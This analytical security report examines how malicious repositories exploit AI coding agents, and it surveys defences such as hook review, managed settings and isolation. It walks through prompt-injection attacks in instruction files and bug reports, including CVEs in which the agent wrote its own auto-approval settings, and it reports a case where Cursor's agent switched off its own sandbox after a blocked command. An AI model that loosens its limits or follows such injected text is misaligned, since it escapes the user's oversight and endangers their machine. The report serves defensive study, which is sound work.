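Relying on users to decline to trust a folder is less promising. Anthropic and Microsoft cited Workspace Trust when they turned down another set of Forever's reports. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Weizman objected that refusing trust makes the tool unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", but he offered no figures.

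A non-interactive run does not give the user that chance. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, found that Codex in this mode carried out instructions from a project's `AGENTS.md` before starting on the user's request.

### How often the model obeys

Other tests also found high attack success rates, though each measured something different. In Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026), agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* cites a study of 314 malicious prompts in which up to 84% of attempts to run a harmful command succeeded. Both figures are maximums, not averages. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) summarises a benchmark of the same name that put malicious text in bug reports. The benchmark ran 4,176 trials on combinations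 of Codex, Cursor and Claude Code with several models, and its headline success rate was 79%. One of its four attack types asked the agent to weaken the project's own `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` or Cursor rules.

Better models help, but an attack in an instruction file is repeated every session. Suppose it works in one session in ten and sessions are independent. The chance that it works at least once in ten sessions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real sessions are not fully independent. GitHub notes that VS Code used a setting that made a model's replies more consistent, so the same text was likely to keep working or keep failing on the same prompt. But the developer's tasks vary, and each new task changes the prompt, so text that failed before may work later.

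The model may not follow even the team's own instructions, so a line in `AGENTS.md` forbidding changes to `.mcp.json` may make such changes less common but can't prevent them.

### When the agent writes the configuration

Text becomes more dangerous when the agent can write the files that start programs. An attacker who can't commit an MCP entry to the project may be able to get the agent to write one. Two flaws from the summer of 2025 followed the same sequence:

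1. The developer asks the agent to look at something from outside, such as a bug report or a chat message.
2. The text contains instructions as well as its ordinary content, and the model follows them.
3. The agent uses its normal editing tool to write a configuration file.
4. The editor notices the new content and applies it.
5. A program starts, or the agent stops asking for permission.

In Cursor, the flaw was CVE-2025-54135, which Aim Security discovered and named CurXecute. GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) explains that the agent could write files in the workspace without approval, except when editing existing dotfiles, whose names begin with a dot and which often hold configuration. If the project had no `.cursor/mcp.json`, the agent could create it without approval, and Cursor would start the server defined there.

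Asking only before changes to existing files makes some sense for preventing accidents, since a new file overwrites nothing, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who cares only about what Cursor does with the file afterwards. Projects that had never used MCP were the most exposed because they had no MCP configuration file yet.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* describes Aim Security's example, in which the malicious text arrived as a message in Slack, a workplace chat service the developer had connected to Cursor. The agent changed the developer's general MCP configuration, and the new command ran before she could reject the suggested edit. This attack required only a message, whereas MCPoison requires write access. Aim Security reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3.9. Its severity score in the CVE record is 8.6.

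CVE-2025-53773 exploited the agent's permission to edit its own configuration. Rehberger noticed that Copilot's agent in VS Code could create and change workspace files without approval, and that its edits were saved to disk immediately. He then looked for a project setting that would give the agent more power and found `chat.tools.autoApprove`, an experimental option that turned off every confirmation. Once the agent had followed instructions in a source file to add the option to `.vscode/settings.json`, it could run shell commands without asking, and in Rehberger's demonstration it opened the calculator.

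In this case, the agent writes its own approval. Workspace Trust did not help because the user had already trusted the folder so they could use the agent. Content-bound approval would help if it covered settings as well as MCP entries.

Embrace The Red dates the report to 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking the problem, which two other researchers had also found, and released a fix on 12 August. The CVE record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives it a score of 7.8 and lists Visual Studio 2022 versions from 17.14.0 to before 17.14.12. It does not list VS Code, where Rehberger demonstrated the attack, so VS Code users could not learn from it which version they needed.

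A tester at GitHub found a related problem in VS Code. He used a GitHub issue to make the agent edit the user's settings, which are stored outside the project, so that an MCP server entry started the calculator instead of the server. VS Code showed "keep" and "undo" buttons for the edit, but the file had already changed on disk, and VS Code reloaded the configuration and started the calculator before he could press either.

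### Protecting configuration files from the agent

The remedy is to make the agent ask the user before it writes to a file that can start programs or loosen the agent's own limits. This works only if the agent asks before the file changes on disk. GitHub reported in August 2025 that VS Code no longer let the agent edit files outside the workspace, and that the preview edition could ask for confirmation before edits to sensitive files.

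An editor can use a list of file patterns to set which of an agent's edits need approval. Snowflake's *Permission modes* documents one such list for an agent that otherwise approves most edits automatically. The list requires approval for edits to JSON files in `.vscode`, everything in `.git`, and important project files such as `package.json` and `.env`. The last matching pattern applies, so a user who adds a broad rule at the end to reduce prompts can cancel the protection above it.

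The list of protected files also has to cover other products' files. Rehberger points out that many developers use several agents in one project, and that one agent could add an MCP server or an allowed command to another's configuration. None of the patterns Snowflake names would match `.mcp.json`, `.claude/settings.json` or `.codex/config.toml`.

VS Code's current protection depends on how the agent makes the change:

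| How the agent changes `.vscode/mcp.json` | What VS Code documents |
| :- | :- |
| With a supported editing tool, under Manual permissions | It can require explicit approval |
| With a terminal command | The approval for sensitive edits doesn't cover it, and the default check on file writes looks only for writes outside the workspace |
| In a session set to "Allow all" | The edit needs no confirmation |
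| In a separate worktree, from the Agents window | The session always uses "Allow all" |

The terminal is the largest gap, because an agent that can't edit a file with one tool can often write it with a shell command. VS Code requires approval for risky commands, but its documentation describes the detection of file writes as limited. These changes are also easy to miss afterwards because, according to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the list of pending edits leaves out anything the agent did through the terminal. A developer should therefore check the changed and untracked files in Git before starting the next session.

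An agent may also loosen its own restrictions without being asked. In one of Forever's browser tests, Cursor's sandbox blocked a command, and the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the malicious page suggested doing so. Help Net Security reports that Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026. It is safer to enforce such limits where the agent cannot change them than to rely on the model to leave them alone.

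The checks can also contain mistakes. Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* quotes a researcher who says he bypassed Microsoft's fix for the Copilot flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) lists VS Code 1.106.2 as the version with the later fix. Symbolic link flaws, including the one Amazon fixed in its coding assistant, show that a path check must use the file's real location.

Even a complete list of configuration files leaves out the scripts they refer to, such as `tools/notes_server.py`. A vendor can't put every script on the protected list, because developers use the agent to edit scripts. It could protect only the few named in an MCP entry or a hook, but the developer would then see a prompt whenever they asked the agent to work on one of them.

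## Attacks that relied on developers trusting a project

Most cases so far are demonstrations in which researchers attacked their own machines, often only to open the calculator. Criminals have used a narrower set of techniques on real people. Datadog Security Labs cites two examples alongside its own tests: fake job interviews that relied on a VS Code task, and npm packages that carried Claude Code hooks. Neither needed the kind of flaw that vendors fix, because tasks and hooks in a trusted folder run by design.

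### A coding test from a fake recruiter

Contagious Interview is a campaign against software developers that has been active since at least December 2022, according to a March report from Microsoft (2026). The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies and imitate a whole hiring process, with technical discussions, an assignment and follow-up messages. Recent targets worked for enterprise solution providers and for media and communications firms. The attackers used to rely on the applicant running an npm package, but they have since added a route through the editor:

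1. The recruiter sends a link to a repository on GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket. One posed as a blockchain game.
2. The applicant clones it and opens it in VS Code, which asks whether she trusts the authors.
3. She accepts, and VS Code runs a task from the project's `.vscode/tasks.json`.
4. The task downloads a backdoor, a program through which the attackers can send further commands.
5. The attackers search her machine for cloud keys, password-manager files and cryptocurrency wallets.

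*Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026), a report from the Apple-device security company Jamf, dates the use of tasks to late 2025 and notes that researchers attribute the campaign to a group working for North Korea. By December the attackers were also hiding code in files that looked like spelling dictionaries. In January they introduced a new backdoor that contacted its server every five seconds. On a machine that Jamf was monitoring, more code arrived about eight minutes after the infection.

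In February, Microsoft (2026) had described a very similar campaign that used repositories disguised as web applications for a technical assessment. Some contained a task that ran when the developer opened the folder. Others started the same malware when the developer launched the application's development server or backend. The attackers had therefore planned for applicants whose editors did not run the task.

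### Hooks inside npm packages

Reports of the npm attack differ on how many packages and accounts were involved. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648*, published on 13 May 2026, describes three packages from one account that imitated known libraries. Singh, in *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions*, counts five from two accounts, all published within an hour. Each package ran a credential-stealing program during installation and contained a `.claude/settings.json` with a hook meant to run the program again at the start of every Claude Code session.

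The hook probably didn't work often. npm installs a package in its own subfolder of `node_modules`, while Claude Code takes shared project settings from the folder in which the session runs. The hook would therefore take effect only if the developer started Claude Code inside the package's folder, or if someone copied the settings file to the top of the project, which Singh mentions as a possibility. The hook's command also looked for the program in the current folder, although the package stored it in `.claude`. The packages show that criminals had thought of session-start hooks by May 2026, but they are poor evidence that a hook infected anyone. The damage came from the installation script, which didn't depend on a trust prompt.

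Mini Shai-Hulud, which also appeared in May, is a worm, meaning malware that spreads itself from one victim to the next. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* explains that the worm searched an infected machine for other projects with Claude Code or VS Code configuration, then added its hooks to them. The developer had probably trusted those folders already and would not be asked again. The hooks helped the malware survive on a machine where it was already running.

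### Worms that commit configuration to real repositories

On 3 June 2026 a related worm, Miasma, began putting the launching files directly into other people's repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) examines a commit to mantine-datatable, a web component for displaying tables. The commit was labelled as a dependency update but added a 4.3-megabyte program and five ways to start it: session-start hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a rule telling Cursor's agent to run it, a VS Code task, and a replacement for the project's test command. The same commit reached five repositories belonging to mantine-datatable's owner, Ionut-Cristian Florescu, within 49 seconds.

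VS Code and Claude Code both ask about trust when a user opens a new folder, so SafeDep is wrong to write that opening such a clone for the first time in either product runs the program with no further interaction. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) more accurately mentions a one-time prompt in most cases. The original claim does hold for some users. Gemini CLI and Cursor's editor ship with folder trust off. A regular contributor to mantine-datatable would already have trusted the folder, so the hook would have started without a prompt.

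The worm also spread to branches that maintainers rarely check. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, a follow-up of 11 June, catalogued 808 malicious commits, all but three forged in the name of a real maintainer. Many carried old dates to match the history around them. One project's maintainers had cleaned its default branch, but the program was still on three others. A Claude Code user who switched to one of those branches in a trusted folder would also get the hook without a confirmation prompt.

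Attackers used a variant called Hades to exploit trust between colleagues. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes the worm using a developer's stolen GitHub token to add the configuration to an internal repository, which a teammate then clones. Hades can also delete the victim's home folder if GitHub starts rejecting the stolen token. Fogel therefore advises victims to disconnect the machine and remove the malware's monitoring service before they revoke the token.

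Attackers were still using the method in the autumn. In August, OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) found an entry in the official MCP Registry, a public directory of MCP servers, whose package was clean but whose linked source repository contained infected settings for Claude Code and VS Code. SafeDep's *DirtyBlanket* mentions that attackers also took over the version labels of a GitHub action and used the action to plant hooks in six popular repositories. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026) reports that in October the security company JFrog found 42 infected repositories belonging to 11 genuine owners, in a campaign that used the automatic features of AI coding assistants.

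### Confirmed victims

These campaigns certainly harmed people, but it is hard to find a victim whose machine is known to have been infected because they accepted a trust prompt.

| Campaign | Confirmed harm | What is known about the route |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Fake interviews, early 2026 | Compromised machines among Microsoft's customers, with no count | Logs show both an editor script and a server start |
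| npm packages, May | None reported | Installation was enough |
| Miasma, June | 123 repositories on SafeDep's first list, 86 of them still infected on 11 June | A stolen token, in the case with published logs |
| Hades, June | About 88 encrypted files of stolen credentials in two GitHub accounts | Not traced to individual victims |
| Shai-Hulud, August | Five infected repositories still online after five days | The owners' accounts were compromised |
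| October campaign | 42 repositories of 11 owners | It spread through npm packages and stolen credentials |

Microsoft's February report comes closest to documenting an attack that relied on a developer trusting a project. One log entry shows a script in a project's `.vscode` folder contacting the attackers' staging server, as would be expected if the malicious task had run. A developer had probably opened the folder in VS Code and accepted the trust prompt, but may instead have been using Cursor, which would have run the task without asking. Microsoft tells defenders to look for suspicious commands started from either editor.

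Florescu is the best-documented victim of Miasma, and a trust prompt apparently played no part in his case. Citing his account of GitHub's logs, SafeDep reports that the attackers used a token created in January for GitHub's command-line tool. He had changed his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but the January token still worked in June because he had not revoked the wider authorisation behind it. The attackers had most likely stolen the token through a compromised package.

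The other owners on SafeDep's list include a Nigerian bank, a cryptocurrency exchange and students at the University of Chile. Their repositories are confirmed to have been compromised, but nobody has published a count of the developers who then opened one and lost credentials.

Reports about Microsoft's repositories overstate what is known. Fogel writes that the worm reached 73 of them. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reported that Microsoft had shut down more than 70 and that the extent of the breach was unclear. HaystackID counts 73 disabled repositories but notes that public evidence does not establish whether they carried the payload aimed at coding agents. SafeDep found the launching files in two Microsoft repositories. In a statement quoted in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, Microsoft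 said it had restored the repositories and notified a small number of customers who may have downloaded content from them. Those customers were not necessarily infected, because downloading a repository does not run it.

A case from September involved an agent more directly. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated an attacker who took over an active AI coding session and stole GitHub tokens. The compromise is confirmed, but taking over a session is different from persuading a developer to trust a folder.

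### A VS Code developer's defence of the prompt

Xhaflaire's report led to a long argument on Hacker News, a discussion site unrelated to the publication above, where Daniel Imms of the VS Code team replied to critics. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* quotes him as saying that "workspace trust is literally the protection here" and reports his view that the victims had bypassed it by granting trust. He added that turning off automatic tasks would not protect someone who trusts a malicious folder, and that anyone unsure could safely stay in Restricted Mode.

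Imms is right about the sequence. In both Jamf's case and Microsoft's, VS Code asked for trust before it ran the task. Techzine's *Misuse of VS Code tasks poses risk to developers* notes that VS Code may not ask if the applicant has already trusted the parent folder.

But the prompt gives an applicant little help with her decision. It asks whether she trusts the authors, and the fake recruiter has spent days or weeks giving her reasons to. It also warns that the project may run code, which she expects because running the project is the assignment. Microsoft describes applicants as highly motivated and short of time, which makes carelessness more likely, but even an applicant who reads the whole warning could still accept.

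Microsoft's February findings support Imms on automatic tasks. With those tasks off, an applicant who started the application would still have run the malware. Turning them off would still protect someone who trusts the folder but becomes suspicious while reading the files, before starting anything. Imms said the team planned to switch the default in version 1.109. OX Security makes a similar case by comparing these settings to AutoRun, the Windows feature that started programs from USB drives until Microsoft disabled it to stop worms. The comparison fits worms better than fake interviews, because a developer who opens a worm-infected repository often has no plan to run its code.

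Restricted Mode would have stopped the task and let the applicant read the code. But she would still have to grant trust to finish most programming assignments in the editor. If she used a separate terminal instead, Restricted Mode would have no control over what she ran there. If she refused to run the code at all, she would have to give up the job application, although the trust prompt describes refusal as a minor loss of features.

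Xhaflaire advises developers to review a repository before they trust it. A review would catch an obvious command in `tasks.json`, but is less likely to catch the altered copy of jQuery, a common JavaScript library, that Microsoft found in some of the fake assessments. Datadog Security Labs notes that a reviewer has to find every hiding place while the attacker needs only one, and says it may be impossible to judge whether a repository is safe. A deadline makes that judgement harder for a job applicant.

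Imms doubted that VS Code would ever open every folder in Restricted Mode, because it would confuse users. VS Code later began opening new folders that way in release 1.126, but an applicant still has to decide whether to trust the folder when she starts the assignment.

### How people answer trust prompts

SafeDep writes that developers click through the prompt without reading it, Fogel that they accept internal repositories by reflex, and OX Security that most people trust repositories by default, but none of them gives figures. Critics in the Hacker News thread described their own experience, including one who had used VS Code for years without knowing exactly what Restricted Mode was. Imms replied that the team had kept the text short on purpose, to simplify the decision. Microsoft's user studies from 2021 are still the closest thing to evidence of how users behave, and they dealt mainly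 with people who misunderstood Restricted Mode.

The campaigns don't show what share of developers chose to trust the repositories, because only some of those who accepted are known, and none of those who refused. If Microsoft found ten infected applicants, twelve people might have received the repository, or a thousand. The attackers' continued use of tasks suggests that the method sometimes works, but it is weak evidence of how often, because adding a task file takes almost no effort and the same repositories had other ways to start the malware.

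Editor telemetry would help only if it separated familiar projects from unfamiliar ones. Suppose a developer opens 200 new folders in a year, of which 196 are her own or her employer's and 4 come from strangers. If she refuses to trust those 4, she still accepts 98% of prompts, which is almost the same rate as a colleague who accepts every prompt, including those for strangers' projects.

In an experiment, researchers could give two groups of developers the same unfamiliar, harmless repository, asking one group only to review it and offering the other a paid assignment that requires running it. They would record who opens the configuration files, who grants trust and who asks for a safer environment to work in. A large difference between the groups would mean that what developers lose by refusing matters more than the wording of the trust prompt.

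## Narrower approvals, settings kept outside the project, and isolation

An applicant who has to run an assignment will usually accept the trust prompt. She may still have some protection if her agent asks her to approve a particular hook, her employer has set limits that a repository can't change, or she has opened the project on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing. Each of these protections leaves some ways for the project's code to do harm.

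### Codex's review of hooks

Codex requires two decisions before it runs a project's hook, one about the folder and one about the hook. Datadog Security Labs traces the arrangement through three versions:

- Since 0.122.0, Codex has not loaded hooks or execution policies (rules about which commands may run) from untrusted projects.
- In 0.129.0, it began to hash the definition of each command hook and to skip the hook until the user had reviewed it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.129*, covered this release on 7 May, including its new `/hooks` browser.
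- In 0.131.0, OpenAI added a full review screen at startup.

Suppose a team commits this harmless `.codex/hooks.json`, whose script prints the team's open tasks for the model to read:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "SessionStart": [
      {
        "matcher": "startup",
        "hooks": [
          { "type": "command", "command": "python3 tools/list_tasks.py" }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex lists the hook but does not run it until the developer trusts this exact definition. In the `/hooks` browser, she can see which file the hook came from and trust or disable it. If a colleague later adds an argument to the command, the definition's hash changes, and Codex skips the hook until she reviews it again. If the colleague edits `tools/list_tasks.py` instead, the definition stays the same, and Codex runs the new script without asking.

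A changed script can run unwanted code, and it can also grant approvals if it serves as a `PermissionRequest` hook. Codex runs this hook when it is about to ask the user for approval, and the hook can answer for her. A developer might reasonably trust a script that approves only the project's test command, but a later commit could make that script approve everything without another review. Adding her own hook gives partial protection, because one denial overrides any approval. Her hook can't stop the project's hook from starting, because Codex launches all matching hooks at the same time.

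OpenAI's Codex skips hooks that nobody has reviewed. This is a sensible default, because a developer who is unsure about a hook can keep using the agent without it. Codex also skips unreviewed hooks in plugins, even after the user installs the plugin. Automation that checks hooks elsewhere can use `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust` to turn off the review requirement for one run. Anyone who reads the script can see that its author chose to bypass review, but the option applies to every enabled hook.

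### The same script without a hook

The hook review led Datadog's researchers to ask whether a repository could get the same result without declaring a hook. They published an answer for Codex and another for Claude Code in August 2026.

In Codex, they used an MCP server. The task script from the example could move to `.codex/config.toml`:

```toml
[mcp_servers.task-list]
command = "python3"
args = ["tools/list_tasks.py"]
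```

Once the user trusts the project, Codex starts this command as it would any project MCP server, without the review that the hook would get. Python runs the script even if the script doesn't behave like an MCP server.

In the Claude Code test, a project's `PATH` setting made the agent run the repository's own `git` script. The script wrote a line to a log file and then called the real Git, so Claude Code received normal output.

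Neither test needed a response from the model or approval of a shell command. Not running Git until the user trusts the folder would not have helped, because the replacement ran after that point.

An attacker who only wants to start a program can therefore get around Codex's hook review by using a different file. The review would stop malware that relied on hooks alone, but the Miasma worm had already planted a VS Code task and a changed test command alongside its hooks. Developers who have just inspected a project's hooks may also wrongly assume that nothing else will start.

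A vendor could make the agent ask for approval before starting a process whenever the command, program file or script came from the project. This would cover both of Datadog's tests. Datadog similarly advises security teams to watch for agents that start Git, Python, Node.js or a shell from inside the workspace. Ordinary Git and MCP activity can look the same, so Datadog recommends combining several signals, such as the program's full path and whether it ran before the first prompt.

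Searching the files by hand is less reliable. Datadog provides a search for about twenty names, including `mcpServers` and `postCreateCommand`, but warns that an empty result doesn't prove a project is safe.

### Why a list of forbidden variables stays incomplete

Anthropic already stops projects from setting some environment variables. Anthropic's *settings reference* names dozens of them, and several joined the list recently:

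- Before version 2.1.251, a project could set most of the variables that choose where Claude Code writes its own files, and those that export the contents of a session.
- Before version 2.1.282, it could set the variables that turn on telemetry and choose where the data goes.
- Before version 2.1.290, it could set the timer on an unanswered dialog.

The reference presents the list as examples, so it may not be complete. It includes `PATHEXT`, which helps Windows decide which files count as programs, but not `PATH`. The list therefore doesn't show whether Datadog's test still works, but repeating the test with a script that only writes to a log would.

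Even a much longer list would have gaps, because a project may use a tool that Anthropic doesn't know about and that loads a file named in a variable. Running Git by its full path, as Cursor now does on Windows, would block the method Datadog used but not an attack through such a variable.

The alternative is a list of permitted variables. Claude Code already has a list of variables that Anthropic classes as safe, such as model choice and timeouts, which it applies before the user has trusted the folder. Anthropic could require the user's approval for any project variable not on that list. Teams would then have to approve some harmless variables, such as the address of a test database, but a variable that nobody had thought about would stay off until approved.

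### Limits that a developer can set for herself

In Claude Code, a project's shared settings override a developer's general ones, but they can't unblock a server that she has blocked in her own file. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* explains that nothing overrides a match in `deniedMcpServers`. However, she has to identify the server by its name, address or exact command, and she can't know in advance what a stranger's project will use.

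An allow list in her own file may not keep out a repository's server. According to the documentation, Claude Code combines `allowedMcpServers` from every source, including the project, unless an administrator prevents it. A repository could therefore add its own server to the list, which is another form of self-approval.

Options on the command line are more useful for a single session. With `--setting-sources` she can leave the project's settings files out, and `--strict-mcp-config` leaves out every MCP server that she has not named for that session:

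```
claude --setting-sources user --strict-mcp-config
```

These options suit the reviewer who wants an agent to read an unfamiliar library. She can first test them on the `project-notes` example, where `started.txt` should not appear. They don't stop the model from following instructions in the source code, and they protect only the sessions in which she remembers to type them.

### Settings that an employer controls

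Managed settings override project settings, user settings and command-line options. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* lists a few exceptions, in all of which a stricter value from a lower level still applies. An administrator can deliver managed settings through Anthropic's web console, through device-management software or as a file in a system folder. If the administrator turns hooks off in these settings, a repository can't turn them back on.

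The strictest control over MCP is a separate file, `managed-mcp.json`. Once an administrator deploys it, Claude Code ignores the servers in a project's `.mcp.json` and loads the ones that the file defines. An empty list switches MCP off almost completely:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {}
}
```

Servers that the organisation provides through another managed setting still load, and so do servers built into the program that started the session, such as the VS Code extension.

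Many employers will want something looser, because teams need different tools. An administrator can publish an allow list and make it the only one that counts:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverCommand": ["/usr/bin/python3", "/opt/company/notes_server.py"] },
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.example.com/*" }
  ]
}
```

When Claude Code checks a local server's command and arguments against a list of approved servers, they must match exactly and in the same order. Anthropic warns against relying on names, because anyone can call a server `github`. Claude Code accepts a name match for a local server only if the list has no command entries, and for a remote server only if it has no address entries. The list therefore needs both kinds of entry to prevent approval by name alone.

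The command in this example needs full paths because approving `python3 tools/notes_server.py` would allow it in every repository, including a stranger's with a different script at the same path. The comparison also leaves out the environment variables in a project's MCP entry, so a project might keep an approved command but set a variable that makes it load other code. A fixed set of servers in `managed-mcp.json` avoids both problems as long as those servers run from folders outside the project, since the project's own entries don't load.

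None of these MCP controls covers hooks or the project's environment variables. An administrator can set `PATH` in the managed settings, which would defeat Datadog's test because the managed value overrides the project's. However, this protects only that variable and forces the same search path on everyone who receives the policy.

Administrators can also make mistakes in how they deliver managed settings. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked managed source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others. If a company sets a default model in Anthropic's console and delivers its MCP allow list through device management, Claude Code applies the model and ignores the allow list, because the console ranks higher. It shows no warning, although the `/status` command names the skipped source. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can set Claude Code to combine the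 sources instead.

Sessions on Anthropic's cloud machines don't read a policy file on the developer's laptop, so they need a policy set in the console. Claude Code doesn't fetch the console's settings if `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points away from Anthropic's API, so a company that routes requests through its own proxy generally needs a policy on each machine.

The main drawback in daily use is confusion. When a new policy blocks a server that a developer already uses, the server disappears from Claude Code's list without a message. Anthropic advises administrators to tell people beforehand. Developers also have to wait for someone to add each new tool.

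Other products need their own policies. In Codex, an administrator can set `allow_managed_hooks_only` to skip hooks from users, projects and plugins and keep those the company supplies. Copilot gained allow and deny lists for MCP servers in August 2026, with the same three ways to match a server, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). Microsoft warns that Claude and Codex can't enforce Copilot's managed controls inside Visual Studio Code, which turns those two agents off when the controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception.

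### Keeping secrets away from the project's programs

Isolation lets the project's programs run but limits what they can reach. Datadog recommends opening unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, even if a quick review finds nothing wrong.

A virtual machine that the developer deletes afterwards has no SSH keys, password files, cryptocurrency wallets or other projects for a malicious hook to read. The hook can still read the project and anything else she put on the machine. That usually includes the agent's login or API key, so a separate key with a low spending limit makes sense. If she adds a token that can push code, the hook can push code too. Copying the whole project back to her laptop would also copy its configuration files.

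A container starts faster than a virtual machine but provides less isolation. It shares the host's kernel and can access any folder the developer connects to it, so it protects very little if she connects her home folder.

If the repository also supplies the container's configuration, the project's author decides how strong the isolation is. A file in `.devcontainer/` can mount folders from the host and define an `initializeCommand`, which runs on the host when the container is set up or started. Datadog includes this setting in its search. A developer who opens a stranger's project in its container for safety could therefore run the stranger's command on her own laptop first. It is safer to use a container definition that she wrote or her employer supplied, and to keep it outside the repository.

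She can also isolate a single server. In Claude Code, a server that she adds privately for one project replaces the project's server of the same name. This command adds a private version of `project-notes` that runs in a container, with no network and with read-only access to the project:

```
claude mcp add project-notes -- docker run --rm -i --network none \
  -v "$PWD":/project:ro -w /project python:3.12 \
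  python tools/notes_server.py
```

The script could no longer read her keys or send anything over the network. It also could not write `started.txt`, so it would probably stop with an error. A legitimate server that needs to save files or reach a database would also fail until she granted each kind of access separately. The container does not affect the project's hooks or any server with a different name.

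### Built-in sandboxes

The agents' built-in sandboxes are easier to use, but they leave out much of what a project can start. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers the shell commands the model runs. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs those commands without it, unless the user or administrator has set `failIfUnavailable`. A project's settings can also list commands to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code ignores that list only when managed settings or the command line make the sandbox mandatory.

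To steal a key, a command has to read it and then send it somewhere. Claude Code's sandbox limits network access to permitted domains, but by default it lets commands read credential files. The Copilot sandbox in VS Code allows outbound connections by default, so it relies more on its file restrictions. A developer who switches between the two would need to tighten file access in Claude Code and network access in the Copilot sandbox.

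NCC Group, a security consultancy, compared Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in a July 2026 white paper by Alex Plaskett. Mitchell (2026) reports in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* that the paper examined how permission models and sandboxing affect each agent's resistance to attack. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the paper's central argument is that these designs vary too much for any one assumption about configuration to hold. The differences between the Claude Code and Copilot sandboxes support that view.

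### Protections compared by delivery route

The table assumes that the developer accepts the trust prompt, and that each protection works as its vendor documents it.

| Protection | Fresh clone | Unpacked archive | Later change to a trusted project | Cost in daily work |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Waiting for trust before running Git or anything else | Delays the project's programs until she accepts | The same, including programs named in `.git/config` | None, because no prompt appears | Branch and file status appear later |
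| Codex's hook review | Stops hooks she has not approved | The same | Stops a changed definition, misses a changed script | A question for each new or changed hook |
| MCP approval tied to the exact entry | Stops servers she has not approved | The same | Stops a changed entry, misses a changed script | A question for each new or changed entry |
| Command-line options that leave out project settings and servers | Stops hooks, variables and MCP servers from those files | The same, but misses `.git/config` | The same as for a clone, if she uses the options every time | She has to remember them, and loses the team's tools |
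| Fixed set of servers in `managed-mcp.json` | Stops the project's MCP servers, misses hooks and variables | The same, and misses `.git/config` | The same as for a clone | An administrator has to add every server |
| Managed allow list of exact commands | Stops servers that are not on the list | The same | Stops a new command, misses a changed script inside the project | Upkeep of the list, and servers that vanish without a message |
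| Claude Code's sandbox | Limits the model's shell commands, misses hooks and MCP servers | The same | The same | Some tools fail until she permits a path or domain |
| Container that she defined herself | Programs run, but reach only what she connected | The same | The same, if she does her everyday work there | Set-up, and separate access for each tool |
| Disposable machine without credentials | Programs run, but find few secrets | The same | Little, because people rarely do everyday work on one | A new set-up for each project, and no direct way to push code |
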